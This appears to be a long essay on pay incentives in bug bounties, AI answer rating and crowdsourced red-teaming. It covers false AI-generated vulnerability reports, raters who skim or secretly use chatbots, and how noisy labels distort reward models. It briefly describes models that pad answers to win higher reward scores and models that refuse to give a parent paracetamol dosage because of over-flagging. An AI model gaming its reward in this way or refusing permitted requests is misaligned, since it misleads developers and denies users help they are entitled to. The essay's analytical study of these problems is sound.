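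Economists have proposed raising the reward over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes an auction designed by Andy Ozment in which the reward starts low and grows steadily until someone reports a flaw. A researcher who waits may earn more and can use the time to check the finding, but might lose the reward to a rival. The organisation would have to choose the starting price and the rate of increase without knowing how hard the remaining flaws are to find or how many people are looking.

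Paying per flaw also gives researchers a reason to split one problem into several reports. If one coding mistake affects three pages of a website, three medium reports to GitHub could earn $6,000 instead of $2,000. HackerOne doesn't deduct reputation when a programme closes reports as duplicates of the researcher's own, so researchers risk little by trying. The steep price list discourages some kinds of splitting, since a medium flaw pays as much as eight low ones. It may even encourage researchers to combine small flaws into one serious attack, which is useful if the attack works. Google reduces the splitting problem by grouping reports by underlying cause before it counts flaws.

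### Why researchers move to new programmes

People tend to find the easiest flaws in a program first. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) studied public records from HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform, in *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*. Many organisations received fewer reports over time, and those that offered larger rewards tended to receive more. This doesn't prove that larger rewards attract more reports, because large companies may both pay well and have more software to examine.

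Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using records of rewards up to February 2016. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined slowly. When the time since launch had grown tenfold, discoveries were about 40% as frequent as before. Rewards were higher on average for flaws found later, but not by enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them.

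To estimate what a researcher could expect from continuing, Maillart and colleagues multiplied how often people reached a given number of flaws by their total earnings at that point. This figure fell by almost two thirds between the first flaw and the tenth within a single programme, but rose by about half across all programmes. So it pays researchers to move on to other programmes, and they seem to do so. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. The records did not include hours worked, so a researcher who stopped at three flaws may have run out of ideas, lost interest or had little time.

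Money is only part of what attracts people to bug bounties. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) report that the researchers they asked saw rewards and opportunities to learn as the most important benefits. The biggest difference between programmes was scope, meaning what a programme allows people to test. Once its easy flaws have been found, an organisation could therefore open a new product to testing instead of raising rewards.

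Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping successful ones, because each person seems to find a limited number of flaws. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this. Thirty people reviewed the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found them all, but a random half of the group would together have found all seven about 95% of the time. GitHub's new price list puts more weight on keeping people who have already done well. That is understandable, because AI has now made reports so easy to write that each extra participant can add many to the queue.

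### What the money buys

Bounties have found many real flaws at modest cost. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, reports that programmes on HackerOne had uncovered tens of thousands of vulnerabilities by July 2019. A study of the Chrome and Firefox bounties, cited by Laszka and colleagues, found them more cost-effective than hiring full-time security researchers. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large set of HackerOne's private data and also concluded that bounties were cost-effective for companies of all types, though Ng worked for HackerOne.

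Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out that the number of flaws reported is a poor guide to what an organisation gains. Its own engineers might have found some of the flaws before any attacker did, and attackers might never have discovered others. An organisation gains very little by paying $2,000 for a flaw its staff would have fixed the following week.

The best evidence on reward size comes from Google. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its top tier from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the bottom tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the months before and after the change, using 957 confirmed flaws from 487 researchers.

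| Confirmed flaws at Google | Before, per month | After, per month |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Flaws in the top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 |

The average payment per flaw rose by 177% and the number of flaws by 37%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.2, meaning that a doubling of pay went with roughly a fifth more flaws. The elasticity for top-tier flaws was about 7, though there were so few cases that the plausible range ran from 2 to 32. The share of flaws in the third-highest tier fell by half. Researchers seem to have shifted their effort towards the flaws that paid best, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, and in this case those were the flaws Google most wanted them to look for.

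The programme attracted no more newcomers than before, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to the size of the bounty, while people who find a flaw during ordinary use will report it for any reasonable sum.

The evidence for an increase is much stronger for top-tier flaws than for the total. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, and when Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared while the top-tier increase remained. They also counted only confirmed flaws, so the study cannot show whether higher rewards brought in more false reports. Google's reviewers had to read the false reports too, and most reports at Google lead to no confirmed flaw.

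### Reputation scores and who may report

HackerOne discourages false reports with reputation points rather than fees. Researchers start with 100 points and gain or lose some each time a programme closes one of their reports.

| Outcome of a report | Reputation points |
|---|---|
| Accepted and resolved | +7 |
| Informative, but no action needed | 0 |
| Withdrawn by the researcher as not applicable | 0 |
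| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. If a failed report would be closed as not applicable, a researcher who cares only about points should submit any report with more than a 5/12 (42%) chance of acceptance. The smallest bounty bonus lowers that threshold to 23%, and the largest lowers it to 8%. The points therefore discourage doubtful reports least when the claimed flaw is most serious, which is also when the money is most tempting.

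Total points also favour people who send many reports. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* acknowledges that the total could hide poor quality behind quantity, and introduces a second score, Signal, the average number of points per report. Signal runs from −10 to 7 and leaves out the bounty bonus. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, it also leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports that researchers withdraw.

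These exceptions protect honest people who report something borderline. HackerOne's *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements* lists peace of mind about informative reports as one purpose of a change to the scores. But the exceptions also make Signal a weak measure of how much work a researcher makes for reviewers. Someone with 10 accepted reports, 10 closed as not applicable and 80 closed as informative has a Signal of 1.0, although only a tenth of the reports led to a fix. A researcher can also send a weak report, see that the reviewer doubts it and withdraw it without losing points, even though the reviewer has already spent time on it.

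Node.js, a widely used open-source system for running JavaScript, set its minimum Signal score at 1.0. The project said in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that it had received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January and could no longer handle the low-quality ones. It usually received six or seven reports a month, according to Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. At first, newcomers could still send a limited number of reports. On 19 February, the project stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from new researchers without a Signal score and asked them to contact its security staff on Slack.

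GitHub's public programme now also has a Signal requirement, but researchers who don't meet it can submit up to four initial reports. This lets beginners report real flaws, but it also lets anyone keep submitting bad reports by opening a new account after every four. Node.js closed that loophole, but doing so added an obstacle for honest beginners. It sends them to Slack, which is a reasonable compromise because a short conversation may expose a worthless report before anyone has to read it in full.

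Such filters seem to reduce false reports. According to Laszka and colleagues, HackerOne told customers in 2016 that Signal requirements and limits on the number of reports had cut the share of invalid reports from 54% to around 25%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from each measure or from anything else that changed.

Their model explains why a minimum accuracy makes people check. If a share Φ of a researcher's suspicions are real, and the programme requires a share α of reports to be valid, the researcher must check at least

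(α − Φ) / (α(1 − Φ))

of the suspicions and drop the false ones. When 20% are real, a 50% requirement means checking three quarters of them, and a 74% requirement means checking 91%.

Laszka and colleagues then simulated a programme with two kinds of researcher, one much better at checking than the other. They compared how much three rules improved the organisation's net benefit, meaning the value of the flaws minus the cost of bounties and of processing reports. Deducting pay for each invalid report improved it by 52%, requiring a minimum accuracy by 31%, and capping the number of reports by 13%. The deduction did best because each researcher could check as much as was worthwhile for them, while a fixed minimum held everyone to the same standard. All three rules could backfire when bounties were low, because researchers stopped taking part. The percentages depend on invented values, such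 as a valid flaw being worth ten times the cost of processing a report.

Reputation may also influence the people who judge reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* compares 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of pairs and the worse result in 25%. In the rest, both researchers had equal reputations. In one example, a researcher with 8,342 points had a report accepted. A researcher with 44 points submitted a nearly identical report about another organisation's website, and it was closed as informative.

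This may be favouritism, but it could also be sound judgement. The same flaw can be dangerous on one website and harmless on another, and the reviewer of the second report gave a reason of this kind. The study also used a model to predict which reports were invalid. Of the reports it predicted to be invalid, reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation researchers and 31% of those from low-reputation ones. Even impartial reviewers would produce a gap like this if high-reputation researchers sent in a larger share of valid reports, since more of the model's rejections would then be mistakes. If there is favouritism, it undermines the filter, because well-known researchers could expect their doubtful reports to be accepted more often, and each acceptance would raise their reputation further.

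### Too many false reports

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Filters and penalties are meant to solve this problem.

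The freeze was narrower than some headlines suggested. Poireault (2026) writes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that people could still report supply-chain problems, such as weaknesses in how Google builds and distributes the software. Rewards in the programme had ranged from $100 to $31,337. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and pointed researchers to its other bounties, which may receive some of the same bad reports.

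AI could help reviewers as well as reporters, but it has to be good at spotting invalid reports in particular. *From Reviewers' Lens* tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on disclosed HackerOne reports. The model accepted nearly every report. Because most of them were valid, it classified 82% correctly, but it caught only 28% of the invalid ones. When the researchers gave it similar past reports, with reasons for any rejections, the share of invalid reports it caught among those about leaked information rose from 29% to 86%. However, about four in ten of the reports it rejected were valid. Newer models may do much better, but a programme that let such a system reject reports by itself would need to check a sample of the rejections.

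### More real flaws than anyone can fix

HackerOne, by contrast, announced in an April 2026 press release that submissions had grown by 76% in a year while the share confirmed as exploitable had "held steady" at about 25%. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, repeated the point in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* and said the increase in submissions was not just AI slop.

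The claim is plausible and fits curl's recovery in 2026, but it comes from a company that was launching a product to check reports. The press release gives no confirmation rate for earlier years and no separate figure for open-source projects, which may be easier for strangers to scan with AI. The remaining 75% probably include duplicates and accurate observations about things nobody could exploit, so they were not necessarily false.

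The workload has grown even though the share of reports that are confirmed has held steady. For every 1,000 reports organisations received a year earlier, they now receive 1,760. Confirmed flaws rise from 250 to 440 and other reports from 750 to 1,320, so engineers have far more to repair and reviewers have far more to reject.

According to HackerOne's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, the number of vulnerabilities resolved each month fell by about 46% while submissions rose by 76%. An organisation that used to confirm and fix 100 flaws a month would, at those rates, confirm 176 and fix 54, adding 122 to its backlog every month. HackerOne found that the total backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws had grown more than 21-fold. That increase may look so large partly because the backlog started out small, but the fall in monthly repairs is worrying by itself.

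A minimum reputation score does little for an organisation in this position, because the reports in its backlog come from the best researchers. It needs more engineers, better repair tools or a way to put the most dangerous flaws first. Extra engineers would not have helped Google's reviewers reject thousands of invalid reports. Some organisations will have both problems. An organisation can tell which it has by tracking its confirmation rate and the number of confirmed flaws waiting for a fix.

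### Paying for repairs

The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, gave 80% of each award to the person who found the flaw and 20% to the open-source project that fixed it, to support repairs as well as discoveries. It paid only after the project had fixed the flaw and published an advisory, so false reports cost the fund very little, but the project's volunteers had to deal with them.

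On 27 March 2026 the fund stopped taking new submissions. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between discoveries and projects' capacity to fix them. It did not blame false reports. HackerOne wanted to reconsider the incentives and meanwhile offered projects free access to its software for managing reports.

Lyons (2026) reports in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* that in May HackerOne cut its award for a medium-severity flaw from $1,843 to $297, or 84%, and its critical awards by more than 75%. It applied the new rates to at least one researcher who had reported a flaw months earlier, although its notice had promised to process active submissions "without disruption". GitHub, by contrast, kept its old rates for reports it had already received. Researchers who can't rely on the advertised award have less reason to spend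 weeks on a difficult flaw.

Lower awards also discourage the wrong people. The cut raises the reporting threshold from about 3% to 17% for a report that costs $50 to produce, but only from 0.05% to 0.3% for one that costs $1, so someone who sends AI-generated reports in bulk would hardly notice. If the effect Google saw with higher rewards also works in reverse, the cut might only slightly reduce the total number of real flaws reported but sharply reduce the number of the most valuable reports.

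The projects' share was small even before the cut. If the published prices are what the finder receives, and the 80/20 split still applies, a project's share for a medium flaw fell from about $460 to $75. A project that confirms only one report in twenty, as curl did in early 2025, would get less than $4 for each report it reads, and would still have to write the fix.

The Patch Rewards Program, one of the alternatives Google suggested during the freeze, pays people for security improvements to Google's open-source projects. To be paid, they have to submit a fix as well as a report, which saves the maintainers some work. But the maintainers still have to review the code, and AI can write a plausible but faulty patch as easily as a plausible but false report.

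## Raters paid by the task to compare AI answers

Most people who rate AI answers earn the same whichever answer they prefer, with no bounty for finding flaws. They gain nothing by exaggerating a flaw, but they can often earn more by finishing each task sooner.

### How developers buy ratings

Developers usually buy ratings from data companies, which recruit and manage the raters. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000. After the two sides agree on detailed instructions, the ratings arrive in weekly batches for about six weeks. The developer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected the data. Outsiders therefore know about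 the work mostly from workers, journalists and lawsuits.

Google hires raters through contractors. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate of up to 12,000 raters at seven to ten firms. The estimate came from someone who had worked with raters at one of those firms, GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic's "super raters", who included writers and teachers, started at $28 to $32 an hour, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. GlobalLogic later brought in new raters through other companies at $18 to $22 an hour.

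The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. On 4 December, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates of $24 to $300 an hour for US work in law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform.

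Raters can't reliably predict their monthly income from advertised rates, because the work can stop at any time. Phoenix New Media's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a feature in Chinese, follows a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya. She joined Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data, and agreed to have monitoring software on her computer. She wrote model answers and detailed criteria for judging them, and other workers reviewed the results. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Her next job was to score conversations between a chatbot and its users. Afraid that this job would end too, she started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

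A time limit can give raters a reason to hurry even when they are paid by the hour. Steve McKinney, who worked for Scale AI through its platform Outlier, alleged in a California class action that the company reduced or refused pay for work that ran over a set limit, according to *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*. Such a rule turns the hourly rate into a fixed sum for each task. Scale AI has also paid $12.5 million to settle claims that it misclassified workers as contractors, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, but the settlement does not prove McKinney's allegation about time limits.

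Companies check on raters in several ways. On Outlier, workers review one another's tasks, and Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* describes a trial that lets them ask for more context on the feedback they receive. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reported accusations that Scale AI was spying on its AI trainers. Companies can also drop raters. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals* reports that one contractor training AI for Uber was dismissed after about a week by an email that gave no reason.

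An entry test doesn't guarantee that the company knows who is rating, because the person who passed it may have sold the account. Platforms pay according to local wages, so European accounts are worth more than accounts in poorer countries, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in them.

### Why skimming pays

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which ten of Google's raters described their working conditions. One had 30 minutes for each task when she started, but about six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which leaves 11 minutes to check their claims and rate them.

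Google had asked for less checking in the past. In its guidelines for Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, it told raters they could rely on what they knew or a quick web search. The guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check," according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug.

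In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Unhappy workers may have been more willing to answer a union's survey, so the share among all raters could be lower. Nobody outside Google can tell how much the shorter timer changed the ratings.

Researchers also pay for hurried ratings. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), raters received five cents per item and had to consider, among other things, whether the information in an answer was correct. The researchers expected each item to take 20 seconds, which comes to $9 an hour. A rater who spent a minute per item would have earned $3 an hour, while one who spent five seconds would have earned $36.

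Review could offset this incentive, but the penalty for a mistake would have to be large. Suppose a task pays $5. A careful rater takes 30 minutes and is right 90% of the time, while a skimmer takes 10 minutes and is right 75% of the time. Reviewers check one task in ten and catch every wrong verdict in those tasks. In half an hour, the skimmer earns $15 and makes an average of 0.075 errors that reviewers catch, while the careful rater earns $5 and makes 0.01. The careful rater therefore earns as much as the skimmer only if the penalty for each detected error is about $154, so withholding the $5 would make almost no difference.

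Losing the account could easily cost that much if the rater expects weeks of further work. People like Katya, who have seen a project get cancelled within days, have less to lose, so a company that cancels projects without warning weakens its best threat, which is closing the account. Workers paid per graph in the planet experiment faced a similar temptation. They hurried and missed more than half of the dips.

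Throwing out careless work is expensive because the workers have already earned their money. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested how people and AI models interpret the word "they", had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers. That raised the cost per 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. Examples from local students cost $69 per 100.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how to measure agreement between raters, recommends basing hourly rates on the time people actually take and paying more for harder items. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers aimed for $12 an hour and topped up the payment when the work took longer than estimated. Paying this way protects slow, careful people, but somebody still has to notice those who stretch out easy work.

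### Choosing without checking

A rater without time to check two answers still has to pick one, and may go by length and layout, which are visible at a glance. Lambert lists both among the common biases in preference data. He also mentions prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence. People who stop reading early would produce this bias, though careful readers may have it too. Direct measurements of how pay or time limits affect these biases are hard to find.

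Raters' preferences may also be weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited through the website Prolific to compare pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. On one trial in five, the page displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

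Low pay probably isn't the main cause, since people miss about 87% of such swaps when they choose between faces. The result may have more to do with how people form preferences. Still, a rater who cannot recognise their own choice a moment later probably did not compare the two answers closely.

Employers often check how often raters agree, but raters can agree without being accurate. *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, paid students by the number of annotations they completed. The students agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. If two raters make independent mistakes, 70% agreement means that each picks the better answer about 82% of the time. But raters who share a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, agree every time, even when the shorter answer is better.

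### Letting a chatbot decide

The quickest way to rate two answers is to paste them into a chatbot and copy its rating. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports an early estimate, made by Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023, that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and work records of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then matched the times to see when someone had consulted it during a task. Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

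The figure leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. Prolific is also one of the better platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. Judging by signs such as pasted text, they suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98%, so a high rate did little to rule out AI use. When they asked another 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, they found no suspected cases.

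Employers rarely punish workers for using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were paid for 99.6% of the submissions they made with ChatGPT's help, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector screens only free text, so it would miss a preference copied from ChatGPT.

Contracted raters may behave differently from people who answer research surveys. Participants used AI more often in longer and better-paid studies, which suggests that raters are more tempted than average to use it on long tasks. But monitoring software may deter some raters, and a contractor can remove most of the problem by finding the few who use AI heavily.

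Paying for better performance could make the problem worse. *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption and Labor Productivity* (Han and Yi, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people, mostly students in Beijing, could pay a small fee to consult a chatbot during three tasks. With a fixed payment, they used it in 45% of tasks. Performance-based pay raised this by 15 percentage points, and prizes for the best-ranked people raised it by about 12. In the task closest to preference rating, predicting which of two videos would get more views, people used the chatbot less and the type of pay made no clear difference. The experiment may understate the temptation to use a chatbot, because participants could not spend the time they saved on more paid tasks.

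Some developers openly allow AI help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* let its annotators use search engines and leading chatbots under strict guidelines, and had models check pairs with objective answers in advance, but annotators still read the answers. Used this way, a chatbot can catch factual errors that a person would miss in a 15-minute review. Secret use is worse because the developer believes it has several independent opinions. If three raters all ask the same chatbot, the developer has paid three people for one chatbot's judgment.

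### Marking errors inside an answer

Some raters read a single answer and mark each false statement or harmful passage. A flat fee encourages them to skim, as it does in comparisons. But if the company counts marks to set pay or to judge who is thorough, raters also have a reason to mark passages they are unsure about. A reviewer who has not read the answer closely may think a rater who marked nothing was lazy, even if the answer was fine.

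UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk looked for ten typos in an excerpt. Many found none. When the basic payment was low, raising the bonus for good work from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of workers who earned it from 21% to 36%. When the basic payment was $1, a bigger bonus raised the share only from 34% to 37%. A $1 basic payment thus improved results nearly as much as a $1 bonus. In the picture-sorting experiment by Mason and Watts, by contrast, higher pay did not improve accuracy.

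An employer who knows where the typos are in a text can pay proofreaders only for finding real ones, but ratings of harm can't be checked against known answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The average rating shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that people often answer such questions without having a settled opinion, in which case better pay alone would not make the answers reliable.

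Suppose a developer trains a filter on raters' flags. The filter learns to predict what raters flag, which is not quite the same as what is harmful. If raters flag a share r of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, then for an answer with probability h of being harmful, a well-fitted filter predicts

rh + f(1 − h).

If raters flag 70% of harmful answers (r = 0.7) and 5% of harmless ones (f = 0.05), a filter that blocks answers with a predicted flag probability above 50% will let through answers that are up to 69% likely to be harmful. The developer could fix this by lowering the cut-off, but only if raters catch every kind of harm equally often. If they catch 90% of insults but only 30% of wrong drug doses, the prediction for a wrong dose never rises above 30%, so a cut-off that works well for insults will let wrong doses through.

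Missing a harmful error can do even more damage when raters compare answers. A detailed answer that gives a dangerous dose may look more helpful than a cautious answer that doesn't. A rater who misses the error will choose the detailed answer, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Training on that score makes the harmful behaviour more likely.

False flags have the opposite effect. If raters flag every mention of an overdose as a precaution, a model trained to avoid flagged answers may refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is too much for a child. Developers may notice this fault more easily than wrong answers, because users complain about refusals, while someone given a wrong dose may not know it is wrong.

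### What random errors do to the scores

The formula that developers use to fit a reward model's scores to comparisons comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, according to RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. If p is the share of raters who prefer A, the formula can be rearranged to give the gap between the two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

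Now suppose that raters record the opposite of their real preference with probability e. A wins when a rater prefers it and records this correctly, or prefers B and makes a mistake. The share of recorded votes for A is therefore

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If 90% of careful raters prefer A and the error rate is 0.2, A receives 74% of the votes, and the learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Raters who choose at random in two comparisons out of five would produce this error rate, because half of their random choices match what they would have chosen anyway. The effect is different for closer and clearer preferences:

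| Careful raters who prefer A | Recorded votes for A | True gap | Learned gap | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

A still wins every time, but the gaps shrink most where the preference is clearest, so the developer can't correct them by multiplying all the scores by the same number. At this error rate, the gap implied by votes on a single pair cannot exceed 1.39, even if every careful rater would reject one of the answers. The penalty for a terrible answer is then too small, and attractive features such as detail or a friendly tone can more easily outweigh it.

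Collecting more ratings makes up for some of the damage. If careful raters would split 60 to 40 between two answers, the errors change the split to 56 to 44, and a developer needs nearly three times as many votes to be equally sure which answer won.

### Habits that more data cannot cure

Extra votes don't help when raters make the same mistake. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but hurried raters make two of every five comparisons. If the hurried raters choose at random, the shorter answer still wins 62% of the votes. If they always choose the longer one, the shorter answer wins only 42%, and a reward model trained on these votes gives the worse answer the higher score. Ten times as many ratings from the same people would only make the wrong result look more certain.

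A model trained on those scores can then score higher by padding everything it writes. Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than subtler biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. A developer can check length by counting words, but needs someone who knows which confident answers were wrong to tell whether a confident tone impressed raters too easily.

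### How much bad data training can stand

Reward models can tolerate many random labeling errors with little loss of accuracy on new pairs, the usual measure. Wenbin Wu swapped a random share of the labels in a public set of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Other research that Wu cites also found reward models robust when fewer than 30% to 40% of labels were wrong.

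Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and random errors rarely change that order until they affect nearly half the labels. They shrink the gap between the two scores sooner. According to the formula, any gap should halve when 25% of labels are wrong. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap halved at about 16%, while in one with 2 billion it took about 33%, more than the formula predicts. Both models are tiny by current standards, and much larger ones might tolerate errors better still.

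When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Reversing every close pair causes more errors than ordinary haste would, because a rater who can't tell two answers apart should still pick the better one about half the time. The experiment better imitates a shared habit, such as always preferring the longer of two similar answers.

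Wrong labels also raised the correlation between the models' scores and answer length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped, which left the labels with no information. Random carelessness can apparently produce a bias towards long answers even if the careless raters have no such bias.

Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a reward model trained on the original labels to judge the choices. As the share of wrong labels rose, the improvement over a random choice shrank, and at 50% it disappeared. Yet even the models trained on the worst data gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of options grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

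Public datasets may already contain enough errors to harm the models trained on them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes research in which a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on either of two popular datasets, scored below 55% on difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers blamed wrong labels. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, also had a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, according to Wu.

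One remedy is to leave out the pairs that raters find hardest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* discarded pairs when an annotator could not decide between the answers. This keeps many random guesses out of the reward model's training data, but it also removes subtle differences that a capable model may most need to learn.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned preference raters to different pay rules and then trained a reward model on each group's ratings. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested two kinds of gold question on 90 Prolific workers, but measured the accuracy of their ratings and did not compare reward models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also proposes a way to improve ratings, by paying bonuses to raters whose answers are consistent.

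Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a company can't judge its raters by the finished model, because training mixes human and AI data from many sources. A researcher could avoid this problem by training a separate reward model for each pay rule. If three groups, one for each pay rule, rated the same 10,000 pairs at $5 a comparison, the ratings would cost $150,000, less than a third of the small contract that Lambert describes.

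The researcher would also need a test set that experts had checked without a time limit. If hurried raters labelled the test set, a reward model that had learned to favour length would score well for it. Since accuracy barely changes when labels are wrong, the same experts should compare the answers that each reward model selects from a large number of candidates.

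## Crowdworkers paid to make AI models fail

Some workers are paid to provoke failures rather than to compare whatever answers a model produces. Developers use these failures to train better models or to test new ones. Some of these workers get a bonus for each failure, and others get a fixed sum for each attempt. Both kinds of pay affect how varied the failures are, which matters because a developer learns little more from a thousand versions of the same failure than from the first few.

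### A bonus for each mistake

Paying per failure makes most sense when failures are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a company that uses a model to keep advertisements away from hate speech. Fewer than one web page in a thousand contains any. If the model misses 5% of those pages, someone who checks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one miss. Attenberg and colleagues instead asked workers on Mechanical Turk to find pages the model would misjudge, and paid them one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed mistake.

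At first, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began showing the model's classification immediately, workers mostly sent harmless pages that the model had wrongly labeled hateful. These were much easier to find than the missed hateful pages that the researchers wanted. Some workers also sent random pages and claimed every time that the model was wrong.

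The researchers then made each kind of mistake a separate task and paid more when the model had been more confident in its wrong answer. Under these rules, 27% of the pages sent in for the hate speech task exposed a mistake, compared with 9% of a sample that students inspected. The 27% is not the model's error rate on ordinary pages. In a quarter of the mistakes that workers found, the model had labelled the page harmless with complete confidence. The bonus worked once it was tied to the right kind of failure. The two methods also found different mistakes, and a classifier trained on either set did poorly on the other.

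### Claimed successes that fail the check

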